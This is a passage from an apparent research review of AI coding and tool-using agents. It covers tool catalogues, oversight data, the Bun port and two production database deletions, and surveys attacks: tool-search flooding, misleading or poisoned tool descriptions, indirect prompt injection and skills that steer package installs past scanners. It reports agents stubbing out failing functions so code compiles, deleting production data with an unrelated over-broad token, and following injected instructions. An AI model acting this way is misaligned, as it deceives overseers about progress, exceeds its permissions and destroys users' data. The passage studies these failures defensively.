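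Twist and Zhang take the share of dependencies with a version as a sign of good practice, and contrast it with earlier research in which models mentioned versions in only about 9 per cent of conversations about libraries. This comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. Go's dependency file requires a version, and npm normally writes one automatically, so the two figures of 100 per cent may be due to the package managers. The Python figure is better evidence, because Python's simplest dependency file allows a name without a version. A range such as `pandas<2.0` also counts as a version, even though it doesn't fix an exact one. A range can still be useful. The first script in the invoice run would have worked if the agent had asked for `pagetext<4`.

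The pull requests add an average of 0.08 dependencies each. If 5 per cent of those dependencies had invented names, as in Churilov's tests, 1,000 pull requests would contain only about four invented names. The real number is probably lower, because an agent usually notices when an installation fails. But pull requests don't include packages that an agent installed during a session and then abandoned, and a malicious package can do damage as soon as it is installed.

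Agents chose a wide variety of libraries, with 1,119 different names among 2,128 new dependencies. Much of the variety comes from a few pull requests that set up whole new projects. The most common additions were tools for testing and development. Maintainers merged pull requests with new imports at rates 6 to 11 percentage points below the average for the same language. Twist and Zhang collected all these figures by matching patterns in fragments of changed files, which can miss some imports and dependencies.

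### A census of MCP tools

Most coding sessions show little about the tools that agents use for other work. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, examines which tools are available to agents, based on 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers. The data run from November 2024, when the protocol appeared, to February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into three groups: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. People who checked samples agreed with 81 per cent of the labels.

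Software development and other IT work accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of server downloads. Action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use in 16 months, mainly because of tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. Payment tools were a small group, but the number of servers that could carry out payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Stein measured use by downloads from npm and PyPI, because nobody outside the companies involved can count the calls. A download means that a person or an automatic process installed a server, but an agent may have called that server any number of times, or never. Download counts were available for only 3,854 of the servers, and they exclude servers that run remotely, such as the accounting company's server in the invoice example.

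The shares for individual kinds of tool also assume that each installation counts as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a server has one tool for reading and nine for making changes, and 100 people install it. The method counts 100 perception uses and 900 action uses, even if all 100 agents only read. The rise from 27 to 65 per cent therefore shows that people increasingly install servers that allow changes, but it is weaker evidence that agents make more changes.

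Software's lead may also be exaggerated, because programmers are most likely to install a server from a package registry. On Smithery, a marketplace that also counts remote servers, IT tools made up about 80 per cent of use. In Anthropic's data on its own API, software engineering made up nearly 50 per cent of tool calls. The three figures measure different things, but software comes first in all of them.

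Stein also looked for servers with at least one sign that AI had helped to write them, such as a CLAUDE.md file or a commit that named a coding agent as co-author. The share of new servers with such a sign in their first month rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026. These figures miss servers written with AI help that left no trace, and they count any server with one sign, even if people wrote nearly all of its code. Some of the increase could also come from newer coding agents signing their work more often. Still, if agents help to write most new servers, they probably also write many of the tool definitions, and those definitions determine which tools other agents find when they search.

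### How long agents run, and who stops them

Anthropic can follow whole sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how long the agent works before it stops. A turn begins when the agent starts work on a message and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

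The rise was gradual and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic argues that its models could already work more independently than people allowed. That is plausible, but harder tasks, slower tools and a changing group of users would also affect the length of turns. In SWE-chat, the median Claude Code turn is shorter, about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile is 55 minutes. Neither figure is comparable with METR's time horizons, which measure how long tasks take people.

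Experienced users supervise Claude Code differently from new ones:

| User's experience | Full automatic approval | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| New | About 20% of sessions | 5% of turns |
| Experienced | Over 40% of sessions | About 9% of turns |

With full automatic approval, the agent acts without asking first. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening. The higher interruption rate among experienced users is some evidence that they do watch, although they may also set harder tasks that go wrong more often. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent of cases). In 17 per cent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

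Anthropic also reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite: the agent asked questions in about 3 per cent of turns, and people interrupted it in 4.5 per cent. The two studies cover different users and may count questions differently. Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of a special tool for asking questions, while Anthropic had a model classify the reasons for stopping, so its count could also include questions asked in ordinary text.

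Most corrections in SWE-chat come after the agent has finished. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 46 per cent of turns, according to a language model's labels. They kept 59 per cent of the code that agents wrote. In 41 per cent of sessions, the agent wrote nearly all of the code that the user kept. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in those sessions, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. The tasks may also have differed, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the agents.

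### What approvals are worth

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with these requests switched off. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the organisers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because they used a test environment with none of their own files at risk. The decline during the session is more informative, since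 every tester had equally little at risk.

A classifier, a model that checks each action automatically, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic used this result to justify making such checks the default instead of asking the user. A full comparison would also include how often the classifier blocks harmless commands.

People pay more attention to plans than to individual actions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. Similarly, in SWE-chat, presenting a finished plan made up only 0.1 per cent of tool calls but was the last call in 14.7 per cent of the turns that users interrupted. However, reviewing a plan doesn't protect the user from a dangerous command that appears later. Agents also often departed from their plans in the experiments by Oota and colleagues.

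Anthropic has less information about human oversight of agents outside Claude Code. It used Claude to assess 998,481 tool calls made through its API and estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 per cent of them. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones. These are upper limits, because Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when none was. Only 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but Anthropic could not tell real calls from tests.

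## Accounts of single projects and accidents

Tests and logs give rates, but they reduce each run to a few numbers. A detailed account of one project can show that agents can do a job and how they did it, but not how often the same approach would work. Suppose 20 teams have agents translate a large program into another programming language, and each team has a 10 per cent chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If only successful teams write about their work, readers will probably see a success even though nine attempts in ten fail.

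Accounts of accidents are also unrepresentative, because people write about deleted databases but hardly ever about cleanups that went well. People who write about single projects or accidents also tend to have a stake in how readers judge what happened.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript code outside a browser. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory that their code no longer needs. Bun kept leaking memory and crashing because some code didn't release memory or released it twice. The language Rust normally releases memory automatically, and its compiler catches many of these errors.

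*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents translated all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May, with Sumner as the only supervising engineer. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

Sumner decided at the start that the agents would translate everything at once and that the new code would follow the old as closely as possible, with improvements left for later. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide for the other agents. A separate group of agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he started the agents on all 1,448.

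The work ran in about 50 Claude Code workflows, each a loop with its own job. Typically one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once in four copies of the repository. The jobs came from a different list in each phase:

| Phase | List of jobs | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | 1,448 Zig files | Two reviewing agents |
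| Compile | About 16,000 compiler errors | The compiler and two reviewing agents |
| Run | Crashes of Bun's individual commands | The commands themselves and two reviewing agents |
| Test | Failing test files | The test suite, finally on six platforms |

The test suite suited this job unusually well because Bun's developers had written it in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite contains 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million individual checks. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

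The reviewing agents caught some faults before any test ran. Each saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code called another library to close a connection, then immediately released memory that the library still needed. The code had compiled and looked plausible. However, the writers and reviewers were all Claude, so they could still share a misunderstanding.

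When a single piece of code failed, its error message became another job on the list. When many agents made the same mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code himself. About two minutes into the full translation, agents that shared a copy of the repository began running commands that set aside or discarded each other's unsaved changes, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when he asked for everything to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins that compiled but didn't do the work. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

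Instructions weren't enough to control tests that wrote gigabytes to disk or started about 10,000 processes. Sumner used the operating system to limit the tests' memory and processor use, but the machine still crashed several times.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the workflows, reading their output and adjusting the loops. Before he merged the result, he confirmed that the tests were really running and read much of the new code alongside the old. The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Prompt caching covered about 92 per cent of the input tokens. Sumner thinks the same work would have taken three engineers a year, but this is an untested guess.

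### After the merge

Sumner merged the port on 14 May. By early July he knew of 19 faults that it had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Bun (2026) announced the stable release on 20 August. Most of the faults came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, the Zig version carried out a necessary step inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Rust removes this kind of assertion from finished releases but keeps it in debugging builds, so automatic page reloading broke in some cases only in the finished releases.

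In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator Kelley (2026) objects to Sumner's trust in the tests, asking why a suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million new lines. Kelley has a stake in Zig's reputation and had fallen out with Sumner, but the objection is sound, because passing the tests shows only that the new version matches the old one in the behavior the tests cover. The reviewing agents checked some of the rest by comparing the new code with the Zig original, but they also failed to notice the missing step.

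Kelley also argues that Bun could have become faster and smaller without leaving Zig. The memory results are harder to explain that way. In one test, after 2,000 builds in a row, the old version was using 6,745 MB and the new one 609 MB. Sumner says the team had tried a fix in Zig but was not confident enough to merge it.

According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics say somebody altered some tests so the Rust version would pass. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, which doesn't rule out alterations. At least one alteration would have been reasonable. One test expected Bun to give up on a very deeply nested file, but the Rust version could read the file because it used less memory per level.

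Willison (2026) provides outside evidence that the port works in everyday use. He found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun. But a lot of work remained after the 11 days. Shortly before the stable release, Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* listed several missed release dates and more than 5,000 open pull requests.

*SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can migrate whole repositories by themselves, gives a better idea of how often such a port succeeds. Agents scored only 5.6 on translating a project into another language, compared with 31.4 on replacing its build tools. A few runs kept the old behaviour by skipping the migration. Of the 340 runs that did migrate the code, 58 per cent passed at least 99 per cent of the fixed checks, but only 26 per cent passed them all. Sumner's project had a supervisor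 who changed the instructions whenever the agents went wrong, so an owner who asks an agent for a port without supervising it should expect results closer to the benchmark's.

### A C compiler from scratch

Sumner's agents had an existing program to copy, whereas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project that began with an empty repository. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 agents to write a C compiler that could compile Linux. They had no internet access and could use only Rust's standard library, so they couldn't search for ready-made code.

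| | Bun port | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable 5, pre-release | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Agents at once | About 64 | 16 |
| Time | 11 days | Two weeks |
| Cost | About $165,000 | Just under $20,000 |
| Code at the start | 535,496 lines of Zig | None |
| Result | All tests passed | 99% on most compiler test suites |

No agent was in charge. An agent claimed a job by adding a small file that named the job to a shared folder, and any other agent that tried to claim the same job had to pick a different one. When an agent finished, the harness started a new session with an empty context, and the new session had to work out the state of the project from notes that earlier sessions had left. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests.

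This way of dividing the work failed when the agents reached Linux. A test suite produces hundreds of separate failures that agents can divide among themselves, but compiling Linux is one large job. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that used GCC, an established C compiler, for most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the resulting system failed, the test compiled more of the files with GCC until it had narrowed down the fault. Each agent could then work on different files.

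The finished compiler had 100,000 lines and could build a working Linux for three types of processor. Progress eventually stalled because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. Carlini added stricter automatic tests, but they only partly solved the problem. The compiler's 16-bit code for starting Linux on a PC took over 60 KB, but Linux allows only 32 KB, so the compiler uses GCC for that part. Even at its best setting, the compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimisation switched off.

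Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, an outside expert known for the LLVM compiler tools and the Swift language, also looked at the code and was generally impressed.

Carlini's account is more informative than a single run because he had given earlier Claude models the same task. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. The point where Opus 4.6 stalled in February is therefore unlikely to be a lasting limit. The comparison with Bun is weaker evidence of what caused success, because Sumner had a newer model, about eight times the budget and an old program to copy.

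### Two deleted databases

In 2026 several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, reported that agents had reached external systems without authorisation during tests. The two accidents described here happened during ordinary work, and in both cases the owner published the sequence of events.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes the first case, from February 2026. The engineer Alexey Grigorev, who published it under the name alexeyondata, ran a platform for online courses on Amazon's cloud service and wanted Claude Code to add a second website. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of them in a state file. Claude recommended a separate setup for the new site, but Grigorev used the existing one to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

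He had also just changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing platform and started creating everything again. Grigorev noticed, stopped the process, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While the agent deleted them with Amazon's own commands, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real platform.

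When the agent could not finish the deletions that way, it switched to `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource listed in the state file. It said that Terraform had created the duplicates, so removing them with Terraform would be cleaner. That made sense to Grigorev, and he let the agent run the command. It deleted the platform's servers, its database with two and a half years of course work, and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see and restored the data 24 hours later.

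Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates but didn't delete anything. The real platform was in danger only once the old state file was back in place, and reading the list of resources to be deleted would have revealed the problem.

The second accident happened in April at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. When it found a mismatch in login credentials, it decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

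It needed an access token for that, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent removed the volume, which held the live customer database, with a single API call. The backups also disappeared from view, and Crane had to restart from a copy that was three months old. His customers spent Saturday morning serving people whose bookings they could no longer look up.

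Railway, the provider, disputes parts of this. Crane says that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but the company had not made the choice obvious. He also says Railway kept separate backups elsewhere and later recovered all the data. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token had far more power than its purpose required and that the API deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Railway's website already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, and the company has since extended the delay to the API.

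Crane relies heavily on the agent's written "confession", in which it lists the rules it broke and says it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The model wrote it after Crane asked for an explanation. The confession may describe the cause correctly, but it isn't a log of how the model reached its decision. The recorded API call is much firmer evidence. The rule quoted in the confession is also about destructive commands in git, the program that tracks changes to code, and doesn't mention cloud storage.

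These are the points at which each run went wrong:

| Step | Course platform | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sound: delete only the duplicates | Faulty: delete a volume to fix a login problem |
| Choice of tool | A command that deletes everything on a list, after the list had changed | A direct API call with a token from an unrelated file |
| Permission | The agent could run the command without a review | The token allowed far more than its purpose required |
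| Check | Nobody compared the list with the duplicates | Neither the agent nor the API checked whether the volume held live data |

A better plan would probably have prevented the second accident but not the first. In both, the agent had met an obstacle and was trying another way round it, as the retry branch of the loop is meant to do. Both deletion commands also succeeded, so a harness that checked only for errors would have recorded a successful step. The agents in the Bun port made similar mistakes when they discarded each other's changes, but this led only to a restart, because the original code was safe and other agents could write the lost translations again.

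## Security tests of the search step

An agent that searches for tools chooses them by names and descriptions that strangers may have written. An attacker can publish a tool that the agent is likely to find, whereas with a fixed list of tools the attacker would have to get into a system that the developer already selected. Jawad and Brunel (2026) point out in *ToolFlood* that publishing in open catalogues such as the official MCP Registry takes little more than a free account or a cheap web domain, and that by default nobody reviews the content beforehand.

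A tool's name also doesn't reliably show who runs it. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,166 servers with 11,536 tools from public marketplaces for *MCP-Flow* and found some servers listed on several sites under different names. They considered tool descriptions the most reliable way to recognise a server, but anyone can copy one.

An attacker can interfere at four points in the invoice run:

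| What the attacker tampers with | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Which tools the search finds | A search for "accounting" returns only the attacker's tools |
| What a tool's description says | The description makes a malicious tool look best, or contains an instruction to send files elsewhere |
| What a tool returns | The text of a supplier's PDF includes an instruction to change a bank account |
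| Which package the agent installs | A skill recommends the attacker's package for reading PDFs |

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Harm in everyday use depends on more than that:

P(harm in a task) = P(malicious item reaches the agent) × P(agent acts on it) × P(nothing stops the action)

Most tests set the chance of encountering a malicious item to 1, because the researchers give the item to the agent. Many also leave out approvals and other safeguards, so the chance that a malicious action succeeds is close to 1. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves a malicious item, the agent acts on 20 per cent of these items, and approvals stop half of the actions. Then one task in 10,000 ends in harm. This is far below the 20 per cent success rate that such a test would find, but a firm whose agents do 10,000 tasks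 a month would still suffer about one successful attack a month.

### Crowding out useful tools

ToolFlood, first published in March 2026, attacks the search itself. The attacker adds many tools whose names and descriptions resemble the requests that users are likely to make. If the search returns k tools for a request q, the attacker fills the whole list when

a_k(q) < b_1(q),

where a_k(q) is the distance between the request and the attacker's k-th closest tool, and b_1(q) is the distance to the closest honest tool. The agent then has no honest tool to choose, however well it judges descriptions.

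Jawad and Brunel tested an attack that adds tools to the catalogue an agent searches. They used 11,759 tools from ToolBench and a search that returned five results. For each of ten kinds of task, such as validating email addresses, they prepared the attack with 100 sample requests and tested it on 50 others. They added an average of 145 tools per kind of task, or 1.2 per cent of the catalogue. These tools filled all five results for 91 per cent of requests. The agent picked one of them in 94.6 per cent of cases with GPT-4o and 95.0 per cent with GPT-5-mini. Adding 200 tools without aiming them at particular requests worked at most 1 per cent of the time.

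In this scenario, the attacker doesn't know the honest tools or the search's embedding model, but in the main experiment the attacker's substitute model was the same as the real one. When the two models differed, the agent still picked an attacker's tool in 89 to 96 per cent of cases, with only 30 added tools. Results for so few tools are inconsistent. In one experiment, 30 tools filled the whole list for 84 per cent of requests, but the published results for the ten kinds of task average only 41 per cent.

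Jawad and Brunel also tried six defences against 100 added tools, with GPT-4o making the choice:

| Defence | Attacker fills the list | Agent picks attacker's tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Filter for hidden instructions | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Word search (BM25) added to embeddings | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| Preferring varied results | 40.2% | 74.6% |
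| Preferring reputable publishers | 56.2% | 68.8% |
| At most two tools per publisher | 0.0% | 41.4% |

The filter made no difference because the added descriptions contained no instructions. The limit per publisher helped most, but all the attacker's tools in the test came from one account. An attacker with three accounts could fill five places again. The reputation test also favoured the defence, because it assumed that the catalogue had already given the attacker a low rating and every honest publisher a perfect one.

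The added tools did nothing when called, so the experiment shows that attackers can make tasks fail, but not that they could steal data. It also covers only open catalogues. In a catalogue like the invoice firm's, the only outsider who might be able to add tools is the operator of a connected server.

### Misleading tool descriptions

An attacker needs only one tool in the list if its description is attractive enough. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) tested descriptions that contain no obvious instructions but make an agent more likely to choose a malicious tool than a legitimate one with the same function. The agent received 10 or 20 tools without a search. The researchers refined the descriptions against Llama 3.3 70B and then tried them on four other models, which picked the malicious tool for 82 per cent of requests on average. GPT-5 did so for up to 92 per cent.

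An agent might pick a plain copy of the honest tool about half the time, so the wording accounts for only part of these rates. A test with three suitable honest tools is more convincing. The agent picked the malicious tool 76 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from a random choice among the four. Five automatic detectors flagged at most 4.25 per cent of the malicious descriptions, and people found them about as suspicious as honest ones. Such wording is hard to filter out because an honest company could also use it to win customers. Dai and colleagues measured only which tool the agent picked and did not build any harmful tools.

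Other descriptions contain instructions for the model. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models in July 2026 with 45 attacks, most of them through tool descriptions. They ran each model with 11 agent frameworks, which are kits for building harnesses, and with OpenAI's plain programming interface. The agent had an ordinary task, a legitimate server with file and web tools, and a malicious server next to it. A monitored web address recorded whether a planted secret left the system. The success rates for some of the models were:

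| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The average attack success rate for all 18 was 22.9 per cent. An attack counted as successful if the agent made a call that served the attacker, even if no data left the system. The secret verifiably reached the monitored address in 255 of 9,215 valid runs, or 2.8 per cent. That figure probably underestimates theft, because in another 1,067 runs the agent called one of the malicious server's own tools, which only recorded the call in the test but could have passed data on in a real attack.

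The newest Claude models resisted the attacks best, but Mistral Large 3 followed the malicious instructions twice as often as the older Mistral Large 2. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the instruction as an attack and then followed it. The attacks were based on published techniques, so the low success rates may partly reflect training on similar examples. Every model also faced the same attacks, and an attacker who adapts to a particular model could succeed more often.

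None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for instructions. In nine of the twelve setups, between 23 and 26 per cent of attacks succeeded. The rate was lower in Pydantic AI, at 16.6 per cent, because it refuses two tools with the same name, which blocked the attacks that reused the name of a legitimate tool. Shaikh and Montaruli also built a simple scanner for descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 legitimate descriptions, often because they mentioned another tool by name. At that rate, it would flag about 22 legitimate tools in a catalogue of 300.

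The researchers reported the problem to four organisations, and all of them rejected the reports. Microsoft, for example, replied that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. A developer who connects an agent to an open catalogue can't assume that the servers listed there are trustworthy.

Resistance can differ widely between models. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), GPT-4o, an older model, followed poisoned descriptions nearly 100 per cent of the time in six high-risk scenarios.

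### Instructions hidden in tool results

A legitimate tool can also return malicious text, such as a web page, an email or a supplier's invoice that contains instructions for the agent. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Choosing tools carefully doesn't prevent it, because the tool works as intended.

*INFUSE* (October 2026) tested 19 models. On average, a language model classified 19.6 per cent of the attacked runs as compromised, while an automatic check found 15.4 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised in only 8.4 per cent of runs, but its score for completing the user's task fell from 75.0 to 52.6 per cent under attack. An attack can therefore prevent an agent from finishing the user's task even when it fails to compromise the run.

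*LivePI* (2026) found attack success rates from 10.7 per cent against Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6 per cent against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rates also depended on where the injected instructions were. Instructions in local documents never worked on Claude Opus 4.6 but worked half the time on GLM-5.

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), changing the harness affected how often attacks succeeded much less than changing the model did. In tests that included legal work, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 58.1 per cent of the time with OpenAI's own kit for building agents and 59.1 per cent with another harness, OpenClaw. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 9.5 per cent with Anthropic's kit and 12.5 per cent with OpenClaw. A low rate doesn't always mean that a model resists attacks well, since attacks on one open model succeeded only 30.9 per cent of the time because its limited context made it miss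 some of the hostile text.

An attacker who can try many times may succeed even if each attempt rarely works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which participants tried to provoke 37 harmful behaviours. In the tool-use tasks, 0.6 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but across all tasks at least one attack worked for 13 of the 37 behaviours. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least one attack worked for each of the 37. The formula for retries also applies to attacks. If each attempt has an independent 0.6 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 45 per cent chance of at least one success. An attacker who can practise on the same model can then publish only the version that worked.

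### Skills that steer agents to a package

A malicious skill can influence which packages an agent installs. Agents are supposed to follow skills, and the same skill can affect many tasks.

Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, added text to an ordinary skill so that a model would use a package of the attacker's choice. They tested five small open models on programming questions from the collection that Churilov also used. An attack succeeded if the chosen package appeared in the model's code or install commands. The researchers compared a plain recommendation with text that an automatic process had refined:

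| Model | Plain, model-written questions | Refined, model-written questions | Refined, Stack Overflow questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 11.7% | 35.1% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1% | 78.6% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 66.7% | 89.7% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 61.3% | 93.6% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 87.5% | 100.0% | 62.1% |

In the Qwen family, the larger models were easier to steer with the refined text, perhaps because they follow instructions better. The refined text worked less well on real Stack Overflow questions than on questions that a language model had written, and less well in longer skills. For Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, the rate fell from 93.6 per cent with a short skill to 58.1 per cent with a medium-length one.

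The high rates come from a setting that rewarded only success, not concealment. When Liu and colleagues removed the package's name from the skill or disguised it heavily, the attack never worked, so a reviewer who looks for unfamiliar package names has a chance of finding the problem.

Automatic scanners did less well. Three scanners that look for known patterns did not flag the skills as malicious, though one gave them a low risk rating. One of four scanners that use language models or agents detected them, as did a commercial service that runs each skill in a sandbox. The researchers then used the warnings from these two successful tools to revise the skill for one model. The scanner no longer raised any issues, and the sandbox service lowered its verdict from malicious to suspicious. The attack still worked 65.5 per cent of the time.

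These tests did not install any packages or include any commercial coding agents. An agent that looks up a package before installing it might notice something wrong. The results show that text in a skill can change which package a model chooses, but not how often this would lead to an infected computer.

### Attacks on public registries

In confirmed attacks, malicious code has reached the registries where agents search. Jawad and Brunel cite two such attacks on npm. In September 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages under their real names. In May 2026, attackers took over the release process of the TanStack project and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, with valid proof of where they came from.

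In both attacks, an agent or a person could have found the right package and still installed malware. Neither attack needed a misleading description or a crowded search result. Checking the name against the registry would not have helped, and the package's age and author would have looked normal.

Evidence about tool marketplaces is less direct. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey as a sign that their scenario is realistic. It found that about 41 per cent of 7,973 remote MCP servers required no authentication, but such servers aren't necessarily malicious, so the survey doesn't show how often an agent would encounter a malicious one.

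## Limits on what a searching agent may do

The owner of an agent with four tools can read four definitions and decide beforehand what the agent may do. This review is less effective when the agent searches for its tools, because the tools it uses depend on the task. The invoice firm's administrator could still read all 300 definitions in the catalogue, but tools can also be dangerous in combination. A tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends email may each look harmless, yet together they can leak the records. Four tools form only 6 pairs, but 300 tools form 44,850, which is too many for anyone to review.

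Anthropic's tool search limits an agent to a closed catalogue, since it returns only tools that the developer has defined. But even a short fixed list may limit an agent very little if one of its tools runs code. An owner who allows `run_command` lets the agent run any program it can write or install. In the SWE-chat logs, coding agents ran shell commands far more often than they searched for tools, so for them the shell is a larger gap in prior review than tool search.

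Search weakens review most when someone else can change the catalogue. An example in Anthropic's Agent SDK documentation connects an agent to a remote server with many tools and uses a wildcard to approve them all in advance. The wildcard would also approve any tools the server's operator adds later.

The table shows what the agent in the invoice run could reach if the firm used only one limit at a time:

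| Limit | What the agent could still reach | Effect on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list with only file reading and `post_entry` | The firm's files and accounts | Fails, because no tool can decode the PDFs |
| Approval for `post_entry` | The other 299 tools, the web and any package | Works, with a pause |
| Automatic check of every action | Whatever the check lets through | Works unless the check blocks a harmless step |
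| Sandbox | From code, the invoice folder and the registry; through tool calls, the whole catalogue | Works |
| Accounting credential for drafts only | Everything, but it cannot make an entry final | Works, but a person has to confirm the drafts |
| Approved packages only | Everything except other packages | Works if somebody has approved a PDF library |
| Plan fixed before the agent reads an invoice | Only the tools named in the plan | Fails if a library has changed and the plan has no alternative |

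### Fixed and run-time tool lists

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, offers both kinds of list for agents that use MCP servers. With static discovery, the developer copies the tool definitions into the agent's package. To add a tool or reword a description, the developer has to publish the agent again, which Microsoft says takes days to weeks. With dynamic discovery, Copilot fetches the current definitions from the server in each session and compares them with the last known set. Before the agent can use new or changed definitions, automatic classifiers check them for injected instructions and breaches of Microsoft's responsible-AI rules.

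*Dynamic Tool Discovery for MCP Plugins* (Levert, 2026) describes an invented insurance company whose helpdesk server starts with one tool for opening a ticket and one for checking a ticket's status. A few weeks later, the helpdesk team adds three more, including one that escalates a ticket. The company's onboarding agent can then escalate tickets without being republished. Dynamic discovery can also narrow access, because the server can offer budget approvals to administrators and only budget requests to other employees.

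New MCP plugins in Microsoft's toolkit use dynamic discovery by default. Levert recommends a fixed list only for a product, compliance or safety reason, such as a regulated process in which somebody must review the exact tools. Administrators see a notice that an agent's tools may change. They have no separate switch for dynamic discovery, so they must accept it, block the agent or restrict who can use the agent.

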